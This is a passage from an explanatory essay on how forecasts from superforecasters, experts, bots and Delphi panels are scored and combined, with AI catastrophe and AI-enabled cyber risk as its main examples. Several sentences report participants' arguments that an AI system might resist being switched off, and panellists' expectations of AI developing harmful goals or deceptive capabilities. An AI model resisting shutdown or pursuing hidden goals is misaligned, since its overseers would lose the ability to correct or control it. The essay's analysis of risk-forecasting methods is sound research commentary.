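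The incentives may have distorted some forecasts. The project assessed forecasters by the Brier score, which rewards honesty, but it paid everyone a flat $150 and published a leaderboard of the top 20. Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar (2014) point out in *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity* that competing for rank can remove the incentive to be honest. A forecaster in 30th place with one question left, who believes an event is 70% likely, gains nothing by saying so and staying 30th, but might reach the top 20 by saying 100%.

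### Averaging log odds and extremizing

The project first combined forecasts using plain means and medians. It later gave more weight to recent forecasts and to people with better records, then pushed the combined forecast away from 50%, a step called extremizing.

Extremizing is easiest to follow in log odds. The odds of an event with probability p are p/(1 − p), and the log odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. Forecasts of 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9 have odds of 2.33, 4 and 9, and log odds of 0.85, 1.39 and 2.20. These log odds average 1.48, which converts back to a probability of 0.81. To extremize, the analyst multiplies the average log odds by a number greater than one before converting back to a probability.

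| How the three forecasts are combined | Result |
|---|---|
| Average of the probabilities | 0.80 |
| Average of the log odds | 0.81 |
| Average of the log odds, doubled | 0.95 |
| Average of the log odds, tripled | 0.99 |

Three people who say 70%, 80% and 90% could justify a forecast of 95%, higher than any of them gave, if they have different evidence. Satopää and colleagues illustrate this with a basket that holds a fair coin and a two-headed coin. Someone draws one at random and flips it, and it lands heads. Heads is twice as likely with the two-headed coin, so a forecaster who sees the flip should say there is a 2/3 chance that the coin is two-headed. If a second forecaster sees the same flip and also says 2/3, the right combined answer is still 2/3. But if the second forecaster sees a different flip of the same coin, also heads, the odds double again to 4 to 1, and the right combined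 answer is 4/5. Both forecasters say 2/3 in either case, so nobody can tell from their forecasts alone which combined answer is right.

Averaging in effect assumes that the forecasters all saw the same evidence. If three forecasters started from 50% and had completely separate evidence, the analyst should add their log odds, which is the same as tripling the average log odds. An analyst who chooses a multiplier between one and three is therefore guessing how much of the forecasters' information overlaps. A wrong guess in either direction can make the forecast worse. Forecasting 4/5 when the evidence supports only 2/3 adds about 0.018 to the expected Brier score, as does the reverse error.

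The project's results fit this explanation. Mellers and colleagues report that a large crowd of people working alone needed heavy extremizing and that ordinary teams needed less. Teams of superforecasters needed none, because they had already shared and discussed nearly everything they knew. Satopää and colleagues found a slightly different result for 44 superforecasters who forecast 123 events. Averaging their probabilities gave a Brier score of 0.132, and averaging their log odds gave 0.128. A method that estimated the overlap from the forecasts and extremized accordingly scored 0.123. This gain is small for 123 events and could be luck.

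Doubling the average log odds of a group's forecasts assumes a starting point of 50%, which can mislead when the event is rare. Suppose three engineers know that a type of device fails in 10% of cases, and each, using separate evidence, puts the risk for one device at 30%. Each has found a reason to raise the estimate, and their combined evidence supports about 86%. Doubling the average log odds instead lowers the forecast from 30% to 16%, because it pushes any forecast below 50% closer to zero. A panel on rare accidents should therefore measure each expert's movement from the usual rate rather than from 50%.

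### The 2022 tournament on existential risk

A good record on questions about the next 12 months may be weak evidence of how well someone can forecast the rest of the century. In the Forecasting Research Institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, held from June to October 2022, 89 superforecasters and 80 experts judged the risks of AI, nuclear weapons, pandemics and climate change, with some questions extending to 2100.

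To find experts, the Institute contacted university departments, company laboratories and organisations that work on existential risk, and advertised on blogs and Twitter. Two analysts screened the applicants by publications and work history. The 80 chosen experts included 32 AI specialists. About 42% of the experts had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, where concern about AI is common, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. AI researchers who thought the subject far-fetched had little reason to apply for months of work on it, so the experts' answers probably overstate how worried AI researchers in general were.

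Participants first made forecasts alone. They then worked in teams of only experts or only superforecasters, later in mixed teams, and finally read another team's arguments. The Institute offered prizes for accuracy and for good written reasons.

Forecasts about 2100 could not be checked in time to award prizes for accuracy, so the Institute used reciprocal scoring for dates after 2030. Each participant also predicted what the other experts and superforecasters would say, and those who came closest scored best. The method encourages participants to think hard about how others see a question, but it rewards them for predicting opinions rather than events.

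Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the Institute, gives these median forecasts. A catastrophe means more than 10% of humanity dies within five years, and extinction means fewer than 5,000 people remain.

| Event caused by AI | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe by 2030 | 0.01% | 0.35% |
| Catastrophe by 2050 | 0.73% | 5% |
| Catastrophe by 2100 | 2.13% | 12% |
| Extinction by 2100 | 0.38% | 3% |

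Different views about when powerful AI will arrive explain only a little of the gap. In a survey after the tournament, the Institute asked participants to assume that by 2070 AI could cheaply replace human labour. The superforecasters' median for extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the experts' from 2% to 6%, so the experts' median was still six times as high, down from about nine. Most of the disagreement was over what such systems would do. Some participants thought that killing everyone, including people in very remote places, would be extremely hard and that humans would defend themselves. Others replied that an AI system might have many methods to choose from, might resist being switched off, and would need to succeed only once.

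Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that after four months of discussion neither side had materially changed the other's views. They suggest that people look for evidence that confirms what they already think, especially when no result will show that they were wrong. In support, they note that the participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the next few years.

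Practical problems may also explain why the groups continued to disagree. About half of the experts dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters. Some participants later said that they were tired by the time the two groups met, and that comment threads were a poor way to resolve such a complicated argument. The tournament shows that this form of debate failed to bring the groups together, but a few days of discussion in person might have worked better.

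Superforecasters did better than experts at reciprocal scoring, which measures how well people predict others' forecasts, and in both groups the people with higher scores gave lower estimates of catastrophe. These results are weaker evidence for the lower estimates than they appear, because the superforecasters' advantage came from predicting other superforecasters, many of whom they knew. They were no better than the experts at predicting the experts' forecasts.

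No formula settles the disagreement either. Averaging the two medians for catastrophe by 2100 gives 7%, and averaging their log odds gives 5%. Doubling the averaged log odds would give 0.3%, a seventh of the superforecasters' figure, the lower of the two medians. This kind of adjustment, called extremizing, makes sense only when people hold different evidence, and these two groups had mostly read the same arguments and judged them differently.

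How the question was asked may matter even more than the formula. When the Institute surveyed the public about extinction, people who answered in odds, such as "1 in 10,000", gave estimates about a million times lower than those who answered in percentages. Superforecasters and experts are more used to small probabilities, so the effect on them is presumably smaller, but nobody tested this.

### Scoring the short-range questions

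The Forecasting Research Institute has since scored 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. Its *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* shows that the clearest misses were about AI. The table gives the probability that each group assigned to what happened.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a test of competition mathematics | 9.3% | 21.4% |
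| Score reached on MMLU, a test of knowledge in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Both groups underestimated progress in AI, the superforecasters by more. But all four errors stem from rapid progress in language models, so they are not separate failures. Both groups overestimated progress in climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters had expected $4.50 and the experts $3.50. Both groups also forecast far too much carbon capture, with the experts' forecast almost twice the superforecasters'. The experts predicted faster change in both fields, which made them more accurate than the superforecasters on AI and less accurate on climate technology.

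Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and both were far better than educated members of the public. But the typical expert or superforecaster beat neither a rule that assumed no change nor one that extended the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, much more than the difference between experts and superforecasters, but the median still did not beat the trend rule. For questions like these, an organiser gains more from asking many people than from choosing between the two groups.

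The Institute also found no significant link between participants' accuracy on short-range questions and their views on long-range risk, including the danger from AI. But there were only 38 questions, and several depended on the same trends, so the comparison could have missed a modest link. If there is no link, nobody can use track records to judge whether 2% or 12% is closer to the truth.

Waiting until 2100 would not help much either. The superforecasters put the probability of no catastrophe by then at 98%, and the experts put it at 88%. If no catastrophe happens, someone who initially thought the two figures equally likely to be right would then give the experts' figure a 47% chance of being right. A single outcome does little to distinguish between two low probabilities unless the unlikely event occurs.

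A more practical approach is to look for earlier events on which the two sides disagree. In a follow-up project, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people in two groups, one that put the risk of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20% and another that put it at 0.12%. They searched for questions that would be answered by 2030 and would change their minds the most. A sceptic can promise to move only so far, because the possible later estimates, weighted by their probabilities, have to average out to the present one. Someone at 0.12% who sees a 10% chance of some warning sign, and would go to 1% if it appeared, must plan to drop to about 0.02% if it doesn't. Writing down both figures in advance makes it harder to explain the result away.

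### Experts and superforecasters in 2026

In June 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute began regularly surveying AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public through its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel. The Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports results from April and May 2026, when experts and superforecasters were much closer on the pace of AI than in 2022. The panel considered AI that can outperform nine in ten professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost. The median expert and the median superforecaster both gave an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that such AI exists. If that happens, the experts' median date is 2050 and the superforecasters' is 2047.

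The 2050 date applies only if the 80% event happens, so the overall chance of such AI by 2050 is nearer 40%. Readers can easily mistake 2050 for the date by which the experts think such AI is more likely than not.

The superforecasters also expected AI models to succeed sooner at software tasks that take a skilled person eight hours. Their median date for an 80% success rate was 2028, compared with 2030 for the experts. Both groups had expected that by the end of 2026, the longest tasks AI could do at that success rate would be ones that take a skilled person about three and a half hours. While the survey was still open, the testing organisation METR published a result of three hours and six minutes for one of Anthropic's models.

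Among panellists who answered in both 2025 and 2026, superforecasters raised their estimate of AI's effect on society by 2040 about twice as much as experts did. They seem to have changed their views more after nine months of visible progress in AI than the superforecasters of 2022 did after four months of argument. But the panel's questions concern AI's arrival and effects, so the figures don't show whether superforecasters and experts now disagree less about how dangerous AI is.

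Like the tournament, the panel has a problem with unanswerable questions, and it sometimes deals with them by asking what its members will think later. This can confuse people who report the results. One early question asked, in effect, what share of panellists would eventually say that AI had progressed slowly, moderately or rapidly by 2030. A forecaster who expects 20% of them to choose "rapidly" may still think rapid progress almost impossible, so the 20% is not the forecaster's probability of rapid progress. The Forecasting Research Institute revised its report after critics objected to how it had presented that question, according to comments on its *Introducing LEAP*.

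### Professional forecasters against bots

Choosing forecasters by track record now also means choosing between people and software. Metaculus, a forecasting website, regularly compares ten of its professional forecasters with ten bots, which are programs that use language models to look up news and produce forecasts. The bots can't see the professionals' answers. For yes/no questions, each side's forecast is the median of its members' forecasts.

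Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports the latest comparison.

| Season | Bot team's score against the professionals, per question |
|---|---|
| Third quarter 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

A score of −20 means roughly that the bots gave the eventual outcomes 18% less probability than the professionals did. At −0.26, the difference is about 0.3%, far too small to distinguish from chance (p = 0.935). Metaculus warned after the spring round that this does not prove a tie. With 99 questions, the data were consistent with a lead of almost five points for the professionals or more than two for the bots. People took nine of the top ten places in the spring and six in the summer, though the four best individuals in the summer were still people.

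Track record mattered as much for bots as for people. The ten bots on the team were chosen for their performance on separate questions, so they were not judged on the same answers that got them selected. When Wilson pooled all 274 bots instead, the score fell to −12.08.

Comparisons with superforecasters are less direct. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were statistically level with superforecasters on the Institute's own benchmark. But the superforecasters had last answered in 2024, so the Institute had to estimate how they would have done on newer questions. Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions and so has an interest in the answer, disputes the result. In *Not So Fast*, the company says language models have not equalled its forecasters in client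 work, though it admits the sample is small.

Some of the benchmark's questions come from prediction markets, and forecasters see the market price. According to *The Copier Line*, 442 of 527 forecasters scored worse than that price, and none demonstrably beat it. A person and a program can reach the same score on these questions by staying close to the market price, so their scores are weak evidence of how well either would forecast where no market exists.

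An agency usually has a conditional question, such as how many patients a device will injure *if* the agency approves it, and these are harder to forecast. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones when the Institute tested them about a year earlier, and that the Institute is preparing a new test. Until those results are available, a bot's record on ordinary questions is a reason to consult it about the risks of a decision, but a weak reason to prefer it to a specialist.

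### Finding an informed minority without a record

Sometimes an organiser has one question, no track records and a suspicion that the majority is wrong. Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017), in *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, proposed asking each person for their answer and for the share of the others they expect to give each answer. The organiser then picks the "surprisingly popular" answer, meaning the one that is more popular than people predicted.

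The best-known example of the "surprisingly popular" method is the question of whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. The capital is Harrisburg, but many people think it is Philadelphia because that is the state's largest city. Suppose 60% say yes and expect 90% of people to agree with them. The other 40% know the capital is Harrisburg, realise that many people don't, and expect 70% to say yes. The average prediction is 0.6 × 90% + 0.4 × 70% = 82% for yes and 18% for no. Since 40% said no, more than the predicted 18%, "no" is the surprisingly popular answer, and it is right despite losing the vote.

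The method works because people with uncommon knowledge often know that it is uncommon, while people who lack that knowledge can't account for it in their predictions. Asking people how confident they are wouldn't have the same effect, since someone who has never heard of Harrisburg may be just as sure as someone who knows the answer.

Prelec and colleagues tested the method on state capitals, general knowledge, the prices of artworks and dermatologists' judgements of whether skin lesions were malignant. Across all the questions, it made about 21% fewer errors than a simple majority vote. Those questions all had known answers, but Rutchick and colleagues (2020), in *Does the "surprisingly popular" method yield accurate crowd predictions?*, tested it on predictions of football and basketball games and the 2018 US midterm elections. It did slightly better than other methods when applied to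 people who had shown expertise in a test, but this advantage was much smaller than the one on questions with known answers.

By the method's logic, an informed minority should know that most people disagree with it. Karger and colleagues found that the participants most worried about AI overestimated how worried the others were about the distant future. This weakly suggests that they were not an informed minority on AI risk, but people can be right about a danger and wrong about their colleagues' views. On a question where nobody has decisive information, there may also be no informed minority to find.

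In a small expert panel, a single person can decide which answer counts as surprisingly popular. With eleven members, for example, each vote is nine percentage points. Members who know the rule can also exploit it by predicting little support for the answer they favour, which makes its actual support look surprising. The organiser can discourage this by rewarding accurate predictions of the vote, as reciprocal scoring does, or by not telling the panel how the predictions will be used.

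## A Delphi study of 272 experts on the risks of AI

When nobody on a panel has a track record, organisers often use the Delphi method, in which panellists answer anonymously over repeated rounds. In late 2025 a team led by researchers at MIT and the University of Queensland used it to compare 24 risks from AI. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports that for 18 of these risks, the panel's average probability of a catastrophe within five years was at least 10%. How far to trust this result depends on both the method and the panel.

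### The method and its record

RAND, an American research institute, dates the Delphi method to its own work in the late 1940s. Norman Dalkey and Olaf Helmer added repeated rounds with feedback in 1953. The method spread quickly. In *The Delphi Method*, Dalkey (1969) guessed that well over a hundred studies were recently finished, under way or planned.

According to Rowe and Wright (2001), in *Expert Opinions in Forecasting*, four features define the Delphi method. Experts answer anonymously, which protects them from dominant colleagues. They answer in several rounds, so they can change their minds without losing face. Between rounds, a facilitator shows them the panel's answers, sometimes with reasons. The facilitator then takes the mean or median of the final answers as the panel's judgement, so the members don't have to agree. The classical version starts with an open round, in which panellists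 say which issues matter and the facilitator builds the questionnaire from their replies. Most organisers now skip this step.

Rowe and Wright also counted the studies that compared Delphi with simpler methods. Delphi was more accurate than ordinary meetings in five studies and less accurate in one. It was more accurate than a plain average of independent estimates in 12 studies, less accurate in two, and tied in two. However, seven of those 12 favorable results were partial or not statistically significant, and most experiments used students. An earlier review, *The Delphi technique as a forecasting tool* (1999), found that Delphi had no consistent advantage over other structured methods. In *Comparing face-to-face meetings, nominal groups, Delphi and prediction markets* (2010), Graefe and Armstrong had 227 people answer ten factual questions and found no significant overall difference between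 the four methods.

The evidence on Delphi's accuracy is thinnest for long-range questions, on which *Risk assessment at AGI companies* (2023) found what seems to be only one study.

### Movement towards the truth or towards the group

In 1968, Dalkey's team asked students to estimate facts from almanacs, such as the number of telephones in Africa. The students saw the group's median and quartiles and then answered again. The median became more accurate on 89 questions and less accurate on 51, and it stayed the same on 80.

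The students' answers converged far more than they improved. How much students changed their estimates depended mainly on how far they were from the group's median, and much less on how far they were from the truth. Dalkey concluded that the answers had converged too much. Someone who saw only the final answers would have thought the group knew more than it did.

The medians improved partly because students who kept their first answers tended to be more accurate than those who changed them. Suppose the true answer is 100. Five people say 120 and don't move, while five say 200 and then move halfway towards the group's average of 160. The new average is 150, which is closer to the truth. But if the five who said 200 don't move, the others go from 120 to 140, and the average rises to 170. The answers converge equally in both cases, so convergence alone can't show whether a panel has become more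 accurate.

Researchers disagree about what feedback adds. Dalkey found that showing people one another's reasons did not increase accuracy. In a later experiment, Rowe and Wright found that people who saw reasons without averages changed their answers less, but more often for the better. Other studies suggest that people who answer again without feedback do at least as well as those who get it. Some of Delphi's advantage may therefore come from people reconsidering their answers.

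Shared bias is another problem. Bolger, Rowe and colleagues (2023) point out in *Virtuous opinion change in structured groups* that an apparent consensus may make people more confident in a biased judgement. Sackman's *Delphi Critique* was harsher, describing Delphi results as "manipulated group suggestion rather than real consensus".

### Who joined the AI panel

Participants in the 2025 study needed at least two years in a relevant job or three substantial research contributions on AI risk and governance. The team invited 826 people from its own database and from participants' nominations, and 163 of them (20%) completed the survey. Others came through professional networks or volunteered through a public form, and the team could not calculate a response rate for these groups. Of the 272 participants, 214 (79%) completed all three rounds, a higher share than in the 2022 existential risk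 tournament, where about half of the experts dropped out.

The participants came from 37 countries, but 79% of the 211 in the regional breakdown were in North America or Europe, and only two were in Africa. Of the 227 in the breakdown by employer, 102 worked at universities, 12 in government and nine at frontier AI companies, which build the most advanced models.

The list of risks came from the MIT AI Risk Repository, which sorts 1,725 risks from 74 earlier frameworks into 24 categories, including fraud, toxic content, job losses and misalignment (AI that acts against human goals or values). Experts rated only the risks they said they knew about. The number claiming expertise ranged from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for AI's lack of transparency.

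### What counted as a catastrophe

For each risk, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, over the next five years. They did this for a "business as usual" scenario, in which governments and organisations add no new measures against AI risks, and a "pragmatic mitigations" scenario, in which they make cost-effective efforts to reduce those risks. The team deliberately kept the second description short, and acknowledges that experts may have imagined different policies.

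The study defined a catastrophe as more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or comparable harm in one of eight other areas, such as a total surveillance state. The financial threshold looks much easier to reach than the others. Equating $100 billion with a million deaths values each death at $100,000, a small fraction of the millions of dollars that US regulators use.

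The team first set the financial threshold at $10 billion, but raised it to $100 billion after a pilot because some of the risks already cost more than $10 billion a year. This left losses between $10 billion and $100 billion without a level. One panellist treated $20 billion as the catastrophic level, apparently by spreading $100 billion over five years, and believed that scams worldwide already exceeded it. Another asked whether to count all harm involving AI or only the extra harm compared with a world without it.

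These were reasonable questions, and different answers could change a probability enormously. An expert who expects AI to add $20 billion a year to the cost of fraud could call a catastrophe nearly certain without expecting anyone to die. The published figures don't distinguish between deaths and financial losses, so a 20% probability of catastrophe can't be read as a 20% probability of a million deaths. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that the thresholds may not be equivalent and suggest a separate Delphi study to agree on a better scale.

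### Three rounds of answers

In September 2025 the experts gave their first ratings and could add their reasons. In October they saw anonymous comments and histograms of the panel's answers, and could revise their ratings. They did the same in November with October's results. For some questions, they also saw an AI-generated summary above the full comments.

In later rounds, the team pre-filled each expert's previous answers to save time. This probably helped keep people in the study, but it makes unchanged answers harder to interpret. An expert who left a probability alone may have considered the other experts' comments and rejected them, or may just have clicked through.

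These are the five risks with the highest average severity under business as usual.

| Risk | Average severity, out of 5 | Average probability of catastrophe, business as usual (95% interval) | With pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities, such as deception or weapons design | 3.49 | 21.5% (16.9–26.4%) | 12% |
| Competitive dynamics, or racing to build and use AI | 3.49 | 16.6% (12.0–21.6%) | 7% |
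| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% (15.1–27.5%) | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 3.47 | 18.0% (12.1–24.8%) | 11% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% (8.9–18.1%) | 5–10% |

With mitigations, environmental harm (12%) and inequality and unemployment (11%) also stayed above 10%, and no risk fell below 5%. The same experts judged both scenarios, so the drop shows how much they think mitigation would help, not that any particular policy works.

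The differences in severity among the top five risks are too small to support a ranking. In a separate question, all the participants chose up to three risks that concerned them most. The most common choice was weapons and cyberattacks, but only 26.8% of participants chose it. If everyone had picked three at random, each risk would have been chosen by 12.5%. Overreliance on AI came eighth on this question but only 20th for severity.

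### Disagreement behind the averages

The intervals in the table show roughly how much each average might change with another sample of similar experts. Individual experts' answers varied far more widely than these intervals. If all 120 people who claimed expertise in dangerous capabilities answered, the interval implies a standard deviation of about 27 percentage points around the average of 21.5%. Since nobody can answer below zero, many experts must have answered well below the average and a minority well above it.

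The median was therefore probably well below 21.5%. As in the earthquake studies, using the mean is defensible, because a small group that sees a serious danger may be right. But fewer than 18 risks might have reached 10% if the team had used medians. The team has published its data, so others can check.

Saeri and colleagues did not test the severity answers for consensus, but they report that the experts still differed sharply over the probability of catastrophe at the end. They give no figures for how the severity answers changed between rounds, so readers can't tell from the paper whether the three rounds made much difference to its best-known numbers.

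The team did test for consensus on who is vulnerable to each risk and who is responsible for dealing with it, using five-point scales. Consensus required at least 90% of answers to be within one point of the median and more than 60% to be exactly on it (the supplement gives the second figure as 50%). Of the ratings with a median of "extremely vulnerable", 81% met both thresholds, compared with only 14% of those with a median of "moderately vulnerable".

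The panel held developers of general-purpose AI most responsible, along with governments, regulators and standards bodies. It considered users and the wider public the most vulnerable, but gave them little responsibility for most risks. Some members disagreed. One compared AI to a knife and argued that responsibility should lie with the person who misuses it. Another blamed security failures on the companies that deploy a model rather than on its developers.

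More evidence would not settle most of the disagreement over responsibility, because the survey defined responsibility as a mixture of who causes a harm, who can prevent it and who ought to act, and the last is a value judgement. Saeri and colleagues make the same point. The panel also included few people from the groups it held most responsible, so its consensus is not evidence that AI companies or governments accept the role.

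### Volunteers and co-authors

As in the 2022 tournament, people who volunteer for a long survey about AI risk are probably more worried about it than their colleagues. Suppose half of a field puts a risk at 5% and the other half at 25%, so the true average is 15%. If 10% of the first half and 30% of the second half reply, the overall response rate is 20%, the same as for the experts the team could track, but the average estimate rises from 15% to 20%. Further rounds can't correct this, and would tend to pull the few sceptics on the panel towards the inflated figure.

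Letting experts choose which risks to rate may add to the problem, since people often specialise in a danger because they think it is serious. The team reasonably wanted judgements from people who understood each subject. It acknowledges both sources of bias but can't tell how large they are. It could have estimated the second by asking each expert to rate a few randomly chosen risks from outside their field.

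Many panellists also co-authored the paper. In *These are the most urgent AI risks, according to 272 experts*, Burnham counts 188 co-authors, five of whom formed the core research team. The paper credits the other 183 with helping in the investigation. If all of them were panellists, they made up two thirds of the panel. The answers were anonymous and the core team did the analysis, so nobody could gain much by exaggerating a particular number. But co-authors have a stake in the paper's reception, and having so many of them makes it harder to find independent experts to review the results.

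### No test of accuracy

The published methods mention no seed questions, so readers cannot tell which panellists give realistic probabilities. In the ice-sheet study, 12 of 20 specialists did too badly on such questions to receive any weight. The AI team could have asked about quantities due for publication within months, such as reported losses from online fraud. A very bad score would have been a reason to doubt a panellist's other estimates, although a good score would not have proved that the panellist could foresee a catastrophe.

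Saeri and colleagues reply that generalist forecasters lack the knowledge to distinguish between 24 technical risks, though they accept that their experts may be less well calibrated. They also say that the panel's answers agree with forecasting platforms to within an order of magnitude. That is a weak check, because a platform forecast of 2% would count as agreeing with the panel's 20%. The Metaculus question they cite also uses a different threshold, of 1,000 deaths or $200 billion in losses.

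The 2022 tournament isn't a good comparison either. Its AI experts gave a median of 0.35% for an AI catastrophe by 2030, but the tournament defined a catastrophe as the death of more than a tenth of humanity, around 800 million people. The two panels could therefore give very different figures even if they agreed about the future.

### Using the results

The 24 probabilities can't be combined because the categories overlap. If an AI system helped someone make a biological weapon, that would fit under both dangerous capabilities and weapons. Competition between companies could also have contributed. Peter Slattery, a member of the core team, described such competition to Burnham as a risk that creates other risks. Treating 18 risks of 10% each as independent would imply an 85% chance of at least one catastrophe. Saeri and colleagues warn against this kind of inference and did not ask the experts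 for a combined probability.

The fixed list also limited what the panel could rank. The harm scale did not include harm to AI systems, so the team left AI welfare out of its main charts and warned readers not to take the topic's low rating as a sign that it is unimportant.

The paper is less careful about the 10% figure. A footnote explains that the averages summarise beliefs and are not calibrated frequencies. Yet the discussion compares them with risk-management limits, citing guidelines for dam safety, and says that many frameworks would treat a 10% chance of catastrophe as intolerable. That comparison needs an estimate of how often the event would happen, which the study didn't produce. Alarm may still be justified, since even a 1% chance of a million deaths would be a reason for strong precautions, but the survey can't show whether 1% or 10% is more accurate.

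The results are more useful for setting broad priorities. A regulator with little time could reasonably look at dangerous capabilities and weapons before most other items on the list, because both score highly on severity and on the question about top concerns. Deciding where to spend money also requires knowing what each measure would cost and how well it would work, which the experts weren't asked. If two risks were equally harmful, and the same budget could cut one from 20% to 19% or the other from 10% to 5%, the second would be the better choice.

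The study's written comments may be more useful than its averages. On misalignment, some panellists expected AI systems to develop harmful goals that nobody knows how to control, while others thought this implausible with current designs. Saeri and colleagues suggest bringing people with opposing views together to work out what evidence would settle such disputes. A regulator could do this for the few risks where the answer would change its policy.

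The five-year horizon also makes some of the forecasts easier to check than forecasts for 2100. In late 2030, researchers will be able to count deaths and estimate losses, but they will have to decide how much of the damage to blame on AI and whether an outcome such as a "global loss of privacy" has occurred. The team could make those decisions fairer by publishing its rules for them now, before anyone knows whose forecasts the rules would favour.

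## Human and simulated panels estimating AI-enabled cyber risk

The AI Delphi panel gave a single probability of catastrophe for each broad danger, so if two members disagreed, readers can't tell whether they expected different numbers of attacks or different amounts of damage. Splitting a risk into parts makes such disagreements visible. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) does this using a separate risk model for each of nine kinds of cyberattack. Nine security specialists estimated the parts of one model. For all nine models, the team also used a simulated panel, in which a language model answers as several experts.

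### Splitting a risk into factors

Each model covers one combination of attacker, target and method, such as criminals extorting money from small companies. The expected damage in a year is the product of four factors:

attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per successful attack

The team, led by the non-profit SaferAI, first set a baseline for each factor, assuming attackers get no real help from AI. It used past cases and figures from security companies, government agencies and the police, and a specialist reviewed each model. In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) report testing one reviewer by falsifying three of the 12 probabilities he received, along with the arguments for them. He objected to all three. The test suggests that he would catch blunders, but it can't show whether he would have noticed a mistake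 that most specialists share.

The chance of success is itself a product, because an attack has to get through several stages. If there are five stages and each succeeds 80% of the time once the previous ones have, the whole attack succeeds 33% of the time. If AI raises the figure for each stage to 90%, the total rises to 59%. Errors compound in the same way, so a panel that estimates 90% for each stage when the true figure is 80% will overestimate the attack's chance of success by a factor of nearly two.

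Splitting an attack into stages makes it easier to judge and shows where better defences would help most. But experts who judge a narrow stage may each picture a different attack, so their combined estimates may not describe any attack that could happen. A detailed model also leaves out routes that nobody thought of, which an expert judging the whole attack might have allowed for. Engineers normally add a catch-all "leak" term for such routes. The team set it to zero for simplicity, which can only lower the estimated chance of success.

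### Asking about hypothetical AI systems

No data connect an AI system's test scores to the damage that criminals do with it, so the experts answered hypothetical questions. The team used two benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks. Cybench has 40 tasks from security competitions, and BountyBench is built on 40 real software flaws. The team picked five tasks of increasing difficulty from each. The experts estimated every factor once for each task, assuming that the task was the hardest an AI system could reliably solve (more than nine times in ten) and that attackers had full access to the system.

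*Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk* used the same kind of question in biology.

In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, 46 specialists gave a median estimate of 0.3% for the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic killing 100,000 people. The median rose to 1.5% if AI gained several hypothetical capabilities.

The answers can only be as good as the link between the benchmark tasks and the crime. Both benchmarks test technical skills, so they are a poor guide to how well AI would help someone deceive an employee, or to how many criminals would try. Murray and colleagues acknowledge this gap but used the benchmarks for such factors because they had no better ones.

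### The IDEA protocol

The specialists followed the IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate), a version of the Delphi method. Experts first investigate the questions and answer them alone. They then see one another's answers and discuss them, mainly to clear up misunderstandings and share evidence. They then estimate again in private, and the organisers aggregate the second set of answers mathematically. In the cyber study, superforecasters led the discussion at an online workshop.

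For each quantity, the protocol asks four questions:

1. What is the lowest plausible value?
2. What is the highest plausible value?
3. What is your best guess?
4. How confident are you that the true value lies between your lowest and highest?

Many other methods fix the confidence level in advance, for example by asking for an 80% range. Here the experts choose it, and the organisers can convert the ranges to a common level afterwards. Suppose an expert's best guess is 20, with a range of 10 to 40 and 60% confidence. Multiplying the distance from the best guess to each end of the range by 80/60 gives an approximate 80% range of 6.7 to 46.7.

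Speirs-Bridge, Fidler and colleagues (2010), in *Reducing Overconfidence in the Interval Judgments of Experts*, tested the four-part question on 79 specialists in health and ecology. The specialists' 80% ranges contained the true value 68.1% of the time, which is still overconfident but much better than in earlier studies. In the two relevant experiments, the four-part question also did better than a three-part version with a fixed confidence level. The estimated benefit was moderate, but the data were consistent with anything from almost no benefit to a large one.

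The order of the questions probably matters less. Asking for the extremes first is supposed to stop people from fixing on their best guess. Mandel, Collins and colleagues (2020) tested this on members of the public in *Effect of confidence interval construction on judgment accuracy*. Asking for the best guess last made no significant difference to its accuracy in eight of nine comparisons, and the order did not affect calibration. If the four-part question does reduce overconfidence, it is more likely because people state their own confidence, which this study did not test.

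The Great Barrier Reef study, *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol*, checked the whole procedure against later measurements. The typical group's 80% ranges contained the true value for 69% of questions before discussion and 77% after, a gain of one question in 13. No group answered twice without a discussion, so reconsidering the questions alone might have helped just as much. Groups of five to nine people did as well as all 58 combined, which supports using a panel as small as the cyber study's.

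Even a small panel has a heavy workload. The extortion model has ten factors, counting each attack stage separately, and every expert had to estimate each factor at five capability levels. Each of these 50 estimates required four numbers, so an expert gave 200 numbers per round, plus written reasons. The work can take up to a month of part-time effort, and the team approached 43 specialists to find nine who would do it. Fatigue may explain why one of them gave the same answer at all five capability levels for one factor, and why another gave a figure only a third of the baseline, apparently without noticing.

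### How uncertainty multiplies

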